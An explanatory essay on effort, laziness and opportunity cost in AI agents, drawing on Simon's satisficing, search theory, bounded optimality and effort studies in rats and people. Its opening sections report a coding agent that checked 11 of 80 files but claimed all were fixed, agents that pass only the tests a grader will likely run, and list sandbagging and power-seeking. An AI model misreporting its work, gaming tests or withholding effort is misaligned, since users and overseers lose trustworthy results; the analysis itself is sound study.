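# Effort, laziness and opportunity cost in artificial agents

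## What effort, laziness and opportunity cost mean for an agent

Effort is the time, computation or other scarce resource that an agent uses on a task. People limit their effort by putting off hard work, settling for good-enough results, and dropping one job when another matters more. Economists and psychologists have built theories around these habits. Users now describe AI systems in the same terms, and some people concerned with AI safety have asked whether a system averse to effort would be less inclined to gather power. Whether these ideas about people apply to a trained machine depends on what the terms mean, and their everyday meanings are imprecise.

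Most of the machines discussed here are language models. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. An AI agent is a language model or other trained system with access to tools, such as a file system or a web browser, that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Economists and philosophers use "agent" more broadly, for anything that chooses among actions.

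An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Developers often shape the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, is used during training. It need not match the agent's utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how strongly the agent prefers them when it chooses. For example, a developer can apply a length penalty, which subtracts a little reward for every token a model produces. The penalty may leave the finished model with a habit of short answers without making it weigh tokens when it chooses.

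### Two complaints about the same machines

In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and repair. The agent opened only 11 of them, but reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up.

In *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. He starts from Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl, who counted laziness among a programmer's virtues. Wall's lazy programmer thinks hard about a simple design now because it will save work later. "Work costs nothing to an LLM [large language model]," Cantrill writes, so nothing discourages it from piling up code. His example is a developer who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with such tools. DTrace,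 a whole diagnostic system for computers, has about 60,000 lines in total. Another engineer inspected the developer's website and found that a single page load included a stray text editor and eight versions of one logo, one of them an empty file.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes a test in which coding agents had to extend their own earlier programs repeatedly. The agents copied and pasted code where they should have reorganised it, and ended up with enormous functions that nobody could maintain. The title calls this lazy, while Cantrill would attribute it to a lack of laziness. Both complaints could be true of an agent that takes into account the effort of present work but not of future maintenance. Such an agent would skip the hard thinking now and leave code that is difficult to work with later. Whether current models are like that is an empirical question.

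### Effort and what it costs

Effort has no agreed definition, even for people. *Efforts and their Feelings*, by Bermúdez and Massin, sorts the existing theories into three families. Force-based theories treat effort as a push against resistance. Resource-based theories treat it as spending something limited to reach a goal. Mediation theories treat it as whatever brings an agent's actual performance closer to the best it is capable of, so a runner who can manage 20 kilometres an hour and runs at 10 is holding effort back. In all three, effort is action directed at a goal, which excludes a muscle cramp and would exclude a computer that heats up for no purpose.

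The resource-based reading suits machines best, because anyone can count tokens, seconds and dollars. Its known weakness is that using the same amount of resources may be hard for one agent and easy for another. Measurement is a problem under every theory. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (Hack, Halperin and Wolff, 2026) reviews the measures used for people, from heart rate and pupil size to questionnaires, and finds no universal marker of effort.

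Tokens are an equally partial measure, since they record how much computation a model used and not how much the task needed. Many language models now have an effort setting that controls how much computation the model uses on a request. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that on tasks models could solve at every setting, higher settings used far more tokens without improving success. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes the same excess in agents that edit files, where a simple find-and-replace job becomes "a small audit". It proposes estimating how much effort a task should require and measuring how far the agent departs from that estimate in either direction, since the same agent may do too much work on trivial edits and too little on a pile of 80 files.

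When an agent puts effort into one thing, the cost is what that effort takes away from something else of value. Economists call this opportunity cost, which Henderson, in *Opportunity Cost*, defines as the value of a resource's best alternative use. Someone who goes to the cinema gives up both the price of the ticket and the pleasure of the book they would have read at home. Buchanan (2008) observes in *Opportunity Cost* that no choice requires a sacrifice when nothing is scarce, so the idea does not apply in that case.

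Buchanan (1969), in *Cost and Choice*, argued that the cost that influences a decision exists only in the mind of the person choosing, at the moment of choice. An observer can time the activity and put a price on the minutes, but that measures something different. An essay on the economics site Econlib argues instead that opportunity cost is an objective fact about what would have happened otherwise. Buchanan's distinction is the useful one for predicting behaviour. The company that runs a model pays for the electricity and hardware behind a long answer, but these are a cost to the model only if they affect what it does. Cantrill's remark is therefore a hypothesis about the model, although it is plainly false about the company's bill.

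### Four hours and two tasks

Suppose an agent has four hours and two tasks, A and B. Each task takes three hours to finish, and each hour is worth less than the one before.

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Task B | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The best plan takes the four most valuable hours, worth 10, 6, 5 and 4, for a total of 25. It spends two hours on each task and leaves both unfinished. A third hour on A would add 1 but displace the second hour on B, which is worth 5. The opportunity cost of finishing A is therefore 5, and doing so would reduce the total to 21.

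The agent stops working on A only because another hour on A is an hour it can't spend on B. The example doesn't make work unpleasant or penalize time spent working, so with six hours the agent finishes both tasks, for a total of 28. The agent still looks lazy to someone who assigned A and doesn't know about B, because it stopped when it had the ability and the time to finish.

If every hour of work instead has a direct cost of 3, whatever else the agent might do with that hour, the four-hour plan stays the same, since all four chosen hours are worth more than 3. With six hours the agent still stops after four, because the remaining hours are worth only 2 and 1. An observer who sees only the four-hour case cannot distinguish a busy agent from one for which work has a direct cost, but can do so by seeing what the agent does with extra time.

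Coding agents often have a single assignment and no other work waiting. If such an agent stops early, a competing task cannot be the reason, but a token limit or a learned penalty on length might be.

### Lazy by whose standard?

From here on, laziness means spending less effort than a stated standard calls for while being able to spend more. The agent must be able to spend more, or a broken machine would count as lazy. The standard is needed because, as the philosopher Katrien Devolder pointed out in an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, we can almost always achieve more by trying harder, so we would all be lazy most of the time if laziness only meant doing less than we could.

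Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *The many faces of laziness*, considers several standards for judging that someone works too few hours: what is normal in their society, what would be good for them, and what they morally ought to do. He suspects that critics of the work-shy usually have the moral standard in mind. He also describes a kind of laziness that needs no outside standard, in which a person believes that making some effort would be best, all things considered, but doesn't make it. The agent with four hours is not lazy in this way, because it does what it judges best.

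The obvious standard for a language model is the user's request. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models requests with several required parts and counted an answer as lazy if it left any out. Every condition tested showed laziness by that criterion, although the models could write at length. The paper concludes that the models "choose not to" write more unless strongly prompted, but the omissions are evidence only of how the models behaved and don't establish that they made a choice.

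A developer and a user may hold an agent to different standards of effort. Nolan recounts that in April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced that spring's complaints to changes the company had made to the product. In March it had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because at high the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, results at medium were only slightly worse and waits were much shorter. Users objected, and the company restored the old default. At medium, the agent was doing roughly what Anthropic had asked for, but less than its users wanted. Anthropic also found two other problems that, like the lower setting, could look like laziness to a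 user: a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction limiting the length of its messages, which had hurt its coding.

### Three senses of "costly to it"

Saying that effort is costly to an agent can mean three things. In the behavioural sense, it means that the agent's choices respond to cost. The agent in the example should go back and finish A if the later hours on B became worthless. A model that writes short answers out of habit, whatever an extra token costs or gains, fails this test, even if a length penalty in training produced the habit.

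In the mechanistic sense, some variable inside the system must also represent the cost and shape the choice. A model could respond to cost without such a variable, for instance if it had learned to give brief replies to requests containing the word "quick". To show that the mechanistic sense applies, a researcher would have to find a quantity inside the network that tracks the cost, alter it, and see the choice change.

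In the felt sense, effort is unpleasant to the agent. Even in people, this can differ from effort in the behavioural and mechanistic senses. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation*, a review of psychological research, notes that a task's measurable demands and a person's sense of effort often go together but can diverge substantially. In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) argue that the feeling comes from resisting a signal such as fatigue, pain or boredom, rather than from measuring cost. Their example is a child deciding whether to do homework. The prospect of a teacher's rebuke is a cost of watching television and may well sway the decision, but ignoring it does not feel like effort, whereas continuing through tiredness does. They are arguing against researchers who hold that felt effort is precisely the conscious measurement of opportunity cost. Neither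 view justifies inferring that a machine has feelings because it is sensitive to cost. The discussion below concerns the behavioural and mechanistic senses, which experiments can test, and leaves open whether any AI system finds work unpleasant.

### Why an agent might do too little

An agent that opens 11 of 80 files has done too little by its user's standard. This has at least five possible explanations, and each implies a different remedy.

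1. Inability. The agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, or run out of room to hold them. Better incentives would not help. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a study of whether language models follow instructions against the user's interest, ran into this problem: some smaller models lost count of the rounds in the task, and a failure to keep count could pass for a refusal to comply.
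2. A mistaken belief that the task is infeasible. The agent could repair the other 69 files but has concluded, perhaps after one failed attempt, that nobody could. Evidence to the contrary should get it working again.
3. Sensitivity to cost. The agent could go on and represents the task correctly, but further work counts against going on. A lower price, or a higher value on the remaining files, should produce more work.
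4. A standard already met. The agent is working to a bar of its own, and has cleared it. Accepting the first option that meets a set standard is called satisficing, and the remedy is to raise the standard.
5. Deliberate withholding, or sandbagging. The agent performs below its ability because the poor performance itself serves some purpose, such as looking weak on a test. More time and clearer instructions would not remove that purpose.

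Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives a practitioner's description of the fourth. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests a grader would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, pass them and declare the job done. In an extreme example that Fu takes from research at Google DeepMind, an agent tests only whether its function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Nolan, classes this sort of laziness as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. Fu prefers to distinguish the two, because the agents Fu watched did only what they guessed would pass, without tampering with the tests or exploiting any loophole.

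The explanations can also combine. A length penalty in training might leave a model with a low standard for finished work, which then leads it to stop early, so both cost and the low standard would help explain why it stopped. None of the five explains the false report that all 80 files were done, because doing too little and lying about it are separate failures.

### Why the cost of work bears on power

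Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, options or control that would serve many different goals. One reason to expect it from capable AI is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Money and computing power, for example, help with almost any goal. The forum post *Laziness in AI* starts from this thesis and objects that ordinary people mostly do not spend their lives accumulating power, even though it would serve their goals too. The post attributes this to their love of comfort and dislike of hard work, and suggests building a similar tendency into machines by penalising hard work.

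The four-hour agent shows both the appeal of the idea and a difficulty with it. Suppose the agent can spend one of its hours securing three more, which leaves six for the tasks. If hours have no direct cost, this is worthwhile because the total rises from 25 to 28. Now suppose each hour of work, including the hour spent on acquisition, costs 3. Without the extra hours, the agent nets 25 minus 12, or 13. With them, it would still do only the four tasks worth more than 3, and the hour of acquisition would cost another 3, so it would net 10 and has no reason to acquire more time.

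Suppose instead that the same hour of acquisition gets the agent six hours of somebody else's labour, with no further loss to the agent. It loses 3 for the hour of acquisition, both tasks get finished, and it ends with 25, which is 12 more than it would have without acquisition. When work didn't count as a loss, acquisition gained it only 3. An agent that counts work as a loss has less reason to gather resources it would have to work to use, and more reason to gather resources that do the work for it.

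Forecasting which systems would seek power therefore requires knowing how averse an agent is to work, and to which kinds. People who replied to the forum post suggested penalizing an AI for the physical energy its plans would consume or for the computation it spends on planning. A penalty on planning would not deter a simple plan that takes enormous energy to carry out. If only energy were penalized, an agent could still scheme at length, as long as the thinking itself used little energy.

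## Satisficing and the cost of deliberation, from Simon to bounded optimality

Thinking takes time and computation, so an agent making a choice also has to settle how long to think about it. The American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon worked on this problem for decades. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he traced this work to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The city's school board and public works department ran the playgrounds jointly, and they kept disagreeing over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising the children. The economics Simon had studied implied that the managers of the two bodies should compare what the next dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't do this because nobody had a way to measure it, and the managers disagreed about what a playground was for.

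### Taking the first good option

Economists of the time assumed that people know every option, can assign values and probabilities to each one's possible outcomes, and can calculate which option is best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replied that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory for creatures with limited knowledge and computing power.

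In Simon's model, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. The dividing line is the agent's aspiration level, and Simon soon named the procedure satisficing. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller needs to know whether the current offer is good enough. This was Simon's answer to the objection an economist might raise, that $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy the seller, who would surely rather have $25,000.

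Satisficing can save an enormous amount of computation. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. A player can instead look for a clearly winning position and check the opponent's replies to the moves that seem to lead there. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The method works because recognising a clearly won position is much easier than giving every position an exact value. It would save little in a game where players could rarely recognise a winning position.

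The aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't, so if no option meets the standard, it eventually drops until one does. An agent that keeps failing can instead keep its standard and widen the search, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relied on widening. He added that if anyone could measure the costs of searching, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But his central argument was that the agent generally doesn't know these costs.

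In a second paper, from 1956, Simon asked how simple a creature could be and still survive by such means. He described a toy organism whose only goal is to eat. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* explains that the organism explores until it finds food, and rests once its energy passes the level it needs. Simon also turned this model into a short story, which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives in a castle with countless rooms, a few of which have food on a table. At first he eats whatever he finds. Searching takes him about three hours a day, and he spends another ten wandering, looking at the murals and daydreaming. One afternoon he walks past a meal because the bread is dark rye and he has begun to prefer white French bread. He soon develops a taste for ripe olives as well, and the daily search grows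 longer. Hugo works more because his standard has risen, since walking through the castle is no easier or harder than before. His earlier idleness was no sign that he disliked walking.

### The economists' version

The economist George Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, treated searching for a good price as a cost to the buyer. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets, even after some haggling, so a buyer could save money by asking more than one. To work out how many sellers to ask, Stigler imagined a market in which half charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. Asking a second lowers the expected best price to $2.25, and asking a third lowers it to $2.125. Each additional inquiry saves half as much as the one before, so the buyer should stop when the next would cost more than it is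 expected to save.

In Stigler's model, someone who settles for a decent price is still maximising, once the cost of searching is counted. Stigler did not mention Simon or satisficing, but Simon saw the model as a retreat. He complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

Simon worked out a house seller's best acceptance price in the appendix to his 1955 paper. On any day, the seller should accept an offer that exceeds what they can expect by refusing it and choosing well from then on. If the seller will take any offer on the final day, the acceptance prices for earlier days can be calculated by working backwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The last day is worth 0.5 on average, so on the day before it the seller should accept anything above 0.5. With that choice,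 the last two days are worth 0.625 on average, so the acceptance price is 0.625 when two days remain after the current one. When three remain, it is about 0.70. The acceptance price therefore falls as the deadline approaches, even though looking for offers costs nothing.

Simon then pointed out that the calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers likely on every later day. He thought a real seller would start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers that came in.

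### When another look is worth its price

A cost for each look can take the place of the deadline. Offers are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they keep coming for as long as the agent wants, and each look costs c. Suppose the agent has an offer of z. The chance that the next one is better is 1 − z, and a better offer exceeds z by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The agent should stop when this equals the cost:

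(1 − z)²/2 = c, which gives z = 1 − √(2c)

It should accept the first offer above this threshold. The threshold stays the same throughout the search because refusing an offer does not affect later ones. The formula holds for costs up to 0.5, above which even the first look is not worthwhile. The average number of looks is one divided by the chance that a look succeeds, which here is √(2c). The textbook chapter *13.5 Search* derives this relation for a buyer looking for a low price. At a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the search takes 5 looks on average. At 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the average is 10 looks.

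An agent following this rule behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 or 0.9. It also does better than an agent that, like Stigler's buyer, decides in advance how many looks to take. At a cost of 0.02 per look, the best fixed number is six, which leaves 0.737 after costs, while the threshold rule leaves 0.8. A maximiser therefore has good reason to take the first acceptable option, and it differs from Simon's agent in where its threshold comes from.

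| Cost of a look | Best threshold | Average looks | Result after costs | Result with the threshold fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

An agent that settles for 0.8 only because looking takes effort will search longer as that effort falls, until it behaves almost like an agent that insists on the best. This matters if computing keeps getting cheaper. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 0.8 still stops after about five looks, however little effort each one takes. Anyone who wants to build a machine that does only enough, as some safety proposals recommend, needs to know which of these agents they have built.

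The two agents also differ in what they gain from more resources. If the cost of a look falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the cost-counting agent gains 0.1 per decision, so it has a reason to acquire faster machinery. An agent that wants only an offer above 0.8, and does not mind how long it looks, gains nothing from the change.

Simon's own satisficer fits neither description, because its aspiration level changes. Simon allowed that in the long run an adapting level might lead to the same choices as optimal search with costs included. Whether it does depends on how the level adapts. Suppose the agent raises its level by 0.04 whenever an offer meets it and lowers it by 0.01 whenever one falls short. The level will hover around 0.8, where one offer in five meets it. If every offer doubled in size, the level would drift up to about 1.6, even though the agent has no information about probabilities.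 But if the cost of each look fell to a quarter, the level would stay the same, because this rule doesn't depend on cost. Simon did suggest that the level might respond to the cost of getting better information, and under such a rule it would rise as the cost of looking fell.

### Deciding how long to decide

To use the threshold formula, an agent has to know how much effort each look takes and how offers vary. Stigler conceded that a buyer who enters a wholly new market has no idea how prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational. The buyer could investigate, but that also takes effort, so the buyer then has to decide how much investigating is worthwhile. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem. Putting the limits of thought into a decision creates another decision about how to think, which creates another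 in turn. Simon similarly complained that models like Stigler's, which were supposed to describe an agent with limited powers, gave it more to compute.

The British statistician I. J. Good took the first step by stating the goal, which he called type II rationality and defined as maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. He called ordinary maximising type I rationality. Good had in mind chess programs, which can examine only a tiny fraction of possible continuations and have to choose which. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked on flexible algorithms, whose answers improve the longer they run. A program using one can stop at almost any point and still have an answer to act on, so when to stop becomes a practical question.

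Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then gave the stopping rule a general form. They defined the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) writes as VOC. For a possible computation k and the agent's current beliefs b:

VOC(k, b) = expected improvement in the decision from doing k and then continuing optimally − expected cost of all that thinking

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value. The house seller's rule is a special case in which each computation means looking at one more offer.

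"Continuing optimally" is the hard part. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows why with an example, and this version adds a game and some numbers to make it easier to follow. A program has to choose between two moves. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either one third or two thirds of the time, and the program considers these equally likely. The program can simulate games that begin with B, but each simulation subtracts 0.005 from its score, while a win adds 1.

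If the first simulated game is a win, the program's estimate for B rises to 5/9 and it chooses B. If it is a loss, the program chooses A. One simulation therefore raises the expected chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.528, a gain well above the 0.005 deducted for each simulation. One more simulation would then add nothing, because it could at most make the two moves equal. A program that looks only one simulation ahead will therefore stop, with 0.523 after the deduction. But two more simulations could change its choice. The best policy is to continue until wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and leaves 0.532 after deductions.

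Hay and colleagues prove that a program that looks only one step ahead when deciding whether to keep thinking never thinks longer than it should, but they note that it often stops too early. So an agent can give up too soon even if it values its time correctly and has no aversion to work. Raising the value of the task might not help much, since the next step on its own would still look useless.

The program in their example can also spend more on simulations than perfect information would be worth. Learning B's true winning rate would be worth about 0.083, but in about one case in 1,500 the program will still be undecided after 18 simulations, which cost 0.09 in total. It should still continue, because it can't recover what it has spent and further simulations are worth as much as they were at the start. Overthinking in a particular case therefore doesn't prove that the policy is bad. However,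 the average number of computations under the best policy is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, which here is about 17.

None of this removes the regress, because properly calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that this calculation is often harder than the original decision. Working programs use crude substitutes, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look.

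### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution was to stop asking the agent to optimise its own thinking and to ask instead which program its designer should install. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

Here M is the machine, E is the range of situations the agent may face, weighted by how likely they are, and V is the program's average score, including anything it loses by answering late. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest score. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must achieve the best results against human grandmasters with the clock running. That program can run without any calculation to justify how long it deliberates. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not yet say which program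 it was.

They could identify the best program for simpler tasks, such as controlling a machine that reads addresses and routes letters. They proved that if each second subtracts a fixed amount from the score, the best program in their setting runs the single reading procedure with the highest score after that subtraction. Suppose one procedure scores 0.80 and takes one second, another scores 0.90 in three seconds, and a third scores 0.95 in ten. If each second subtracts 0.03, their net scores are 0.77, 0.81 and 0.65, so the sorter should use the three-second procedure.

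This sorter limits its effort as well as any program could, but it never weighs effort against anything, because its designer did that for it. It would still take three seconds on each letter if time were unlimited, even though the ten-second procedure would then be better. Effort is therefore not costly to it in the behavioural sense. Nor is effort costly in the mechanistic sense, because the sorter has no variable for the cost. Stopping at a sensible point is thus poor evidence that a machine represents the cost of its work.

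An aspiration level can still be useful in such a design. Russell and Subramanian describe a program for cases where the designer does not know in advance how urgent the task will be. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, it can match programs designed for each particular deadline. But when time has a steady cost instead of a deadline, the program has no rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, equal to the quality at which a purpose-built program would have acted, and it stops when its answer reaches that level. Simon's rule performs well here because someone who knows the cost of time has set the level.

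A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine and the situations its designer expects, so it may do badly when either changes. Finding it also takes effort, and the designer has to decide how long to search. The regress therefore returns at the design stage, where it matters less because one search can serve millions of later decisions. Russell and Subramanian expected strict optimality to be out of reach for most interesting programs, so they proposed a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match any rival on the original machine. Psychologists later applied the same approach to human thought under the name resource-rational analysis.

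### Is not bothering a mistake?

Suppose each look costs 0.005 and the agent accepts an offer of 0.82, although the best threshold is 0.9. Another look would have gained it about 0.016 on average, more than three times the cost. If the agent knew the cost and the range of offers, it made a mistake. If it learned its standard in a poorer market and had no sign that things had improved, the result is just as disappointing, but its method may have been sensible. Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns the choice an agent ends up with, from procedural rationality, which concerns how it got there.

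Philosophers disagree about whether a good method excuses a bad choice. Thorstad discusses one approach that weakens the demands of rationality and another on which an act is rational if the deliberation behind it was rational. He prefers to judge the deliberation and the act separately, so that an agent can deliberate rationally and still act irrationally. The mail sorter example makes this easy to accept, because the sorter is still running the right program when it misreads an address and sends a letter to the wrong place.

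We could also say that the agent made no mistake and has a higher search cost than we thought. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal at some search cost, so an economist can always describe a satisficer as a maximiser with that cost. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, objects that economists who reinterpreted bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints abandoned Simon's project of studying how people actually decide when they cannot know the probabilities. The redescription is harmless while conditions stay the same, but it also predicts how the agent will respond when they change, and that prediction can be wrong. The three agents below all start with a threshold of 0.8 and a cost of 0.02 per look. The adaptive one uses the steps of 0.04 and 0.01 described earlier, and has had time to adjust.

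| Agent | Threshold at the start | Looks four times cheaper | Offers twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cost of looking | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Adapts to success and failure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Has a fixed standard | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Larger offers would expose the agent with the fixed standard but would barely separate the other two. Cheaper looks would separate those.

By 1978, Simon thought the evidence already showed that people don't maximise expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people sometimes give far too little weight to what they already know, and Howard Kunreuther's group had found large departures from expected-utility theory in decisions about flood insurance. Economists claimed only that people behave as if they had done the calculations, and Simon argued that people don't even do that. These findings are strong evidence against the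 view that people are maximisers who can think without using time or effort. They are weaker evidence against the view that people maximise while taking that time and effort into account, because such people would take shortcuts too. To test the second view, an experimenter has to change how much time or effort thinking takes, or how much people gain from it, and see whether they think more or less.

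## Effort in animals and people, and what resource-rational models explain

Psychologists have compared easy and hard routes to the same reward since at least the 1920s, mostly with physical work. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull stated the usual result as the law of less work. If two courses of action have brought an animal the same reward equally often, and one takes more work, "the organism will gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence". Later writers assumed that the law covers thinking too. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found no direct test of that assumption, so they tested it themselves in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

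### Choosing the easier deck

In their first experiment, 43 people each drew 500 cards, choosing between two decks on a screen each time. Each card showed a coloured digit. If it was blue, the person said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so the person could usually repeat the same judgement. In the other it matched only 10% of the time, so the person usually had to switch. Nobody told the participants about this difference. On average they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

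The experimenters had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so choosing the easier deck would not let them finish early. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain the preference of the 14 people who made proportionally more mistakes on the easier deck, yet still chose it 80% of the time. Another 12 people never noticed any difference between the decks and chose the easier one 71% of the time, so not everyone was trying to do what the experimenters seemed to want. In another experiment, people checking subtractions chose the ones that required no carrying 73% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a repeat of the digit task with about 800 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time.

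Harder judgements also take longer, so people might simply want to answer quickly. To test this, Kool and colleagues designed a game in which players could choose to fill a board with pieces or clear it. Partway through many games, the number of pieces suddenly changed, which could turn a nearly full board into a nearly empty one. A player who had been filling the board would then finish sooner by clearing it, but would have to reverse the rule for which key to press. Players pursued the slower goal in 43% of such cases, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no rule to reverse. They accepted a slower finish to avoid a mental switch. When other players received one or ten cents for each finished game, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

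These people avoided mental effort when nothing was at stake but accepted it for a few cents. Judged by their choices, effort had a modest cost, which varied between people. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured that cost in money, by how much of a reward people would give up to do an easier task instead. Low ability doesn't fully explain the avoidance. In one of Kool's experiments, the people slowed most by switching avoided it most, but in the sample of 800, people with higher IQs avoided the harder deck slightly more than others did.

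### The cost of sloth

Hull's law is easy to explain for physical work, which uses energy. It is harder to explain for thinking, because a brain doing hard arithmetic uses only slightly more energy than one that is daydreaming. One explanation is opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the animal could have been doing. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) modelled this mathematically for physical actions in *Tonic dopamine*.

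Their simulated rat is in a box with a lever and a food tray. It repeatedly chooses an action, such as pressing the lever or grooming, and how long to take over it. Acting fast is tiring, so an action that takes time t has a cost of C/t, where C measures how tiring speed is. Acting slowly wastes time. If the rat earns an average of R per second, after subtracting its costs, then spending t seconds on one action forgoes about R × t. Niv and colleagues call this "the cost of sloth". The rat should choose the t that minimises

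C/t + Rt

A slightly longer delay saves C/t² in tiredness and forgoes R in reward per unit of added time. These are equal at the best delay, t = √(C/R). The totals below are for C = 4.

| Delay t | Total cost when R = 1 | Total cost when R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | **8** |
| 2 | **4** | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 |

When the average reward rises from 1 to 4, the best delay falls from 2 to 1. This formula holds when food depends on the number of presses. When food depends partly on waiting, the calculation is more complicated, but the best delay still gets shorter as the average reward rises.

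R depends in turn on how fast the rat works. In the simplest case, where the rat only presses and each press earns a pellet worth u, the average reward is R = (u − C/t)/t. Combining this with the formula for the best delay gives t = 2C/u. Raising the pellet's worth from 4 to 8 shortens the delay from 2 to 1 and raises R from 1 to 4. A rat hungry enough to value food twice as much should therefore press twice as fast.

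The hungry rat should also groom faster, although grooming earns it no food, because grooming slowly keeps it away from the lever for longer. This explains the old puzzle of why hungry rats do everything more quickly, even pressing a lever for water. A well-fed rat in the same box looks lazy because its time is worth less, although pressing is just as tiring for it as for the hungry one.

In this model, a high opportunity cost makes the animal work harder, whereas the agent with four hours and two tasks responded to one by abandoning task A. Both responses end the current activity sooner. Which one an agent uses depends on whether it can speed up and whether it has to finish.

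Niv and colleagues also suggested that the brain represents R, the average reward, through the slowly changing background level of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another. If so, effort would be costly to a rat in the mechanistic sense as well, and an experimenter could change how fast the rat works by changing its dopamine level. Niv and colleagues simulated a loss of dopamine by cutting the rat's estimate of R to 40% of its true value. By the formula, this lengthens each delay by about 58%.

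The evidence on people is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when average rewards were higher, and this effect was stronger after they took L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost*, a 2016 test of the theory on healthy volunteers, reports that dopamine changed how vigorously people acted, but not through opportunity cost. Dopamine clearly affects effort, but Niv and colleagues may have been wrong that it represents opportunity cost.

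### Why thinking might feel like work

Niv's model penalises the rat only for fatigue and time. The players who kept filling a nearly empty board took extra time to avoid a switch, so they must have been saving something else. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) suggest that it was executive function, which people use to hold rules in mind, resist distraction and change plans. A person can apply executive function to only a few tasks at once, so using it on one task has an opportunity cost. In their theory, the unpleasant feeling of effort is how a person experiences the brain's running comparison of costs and benefits, and it pushes the person to stop using executive function on the current task.

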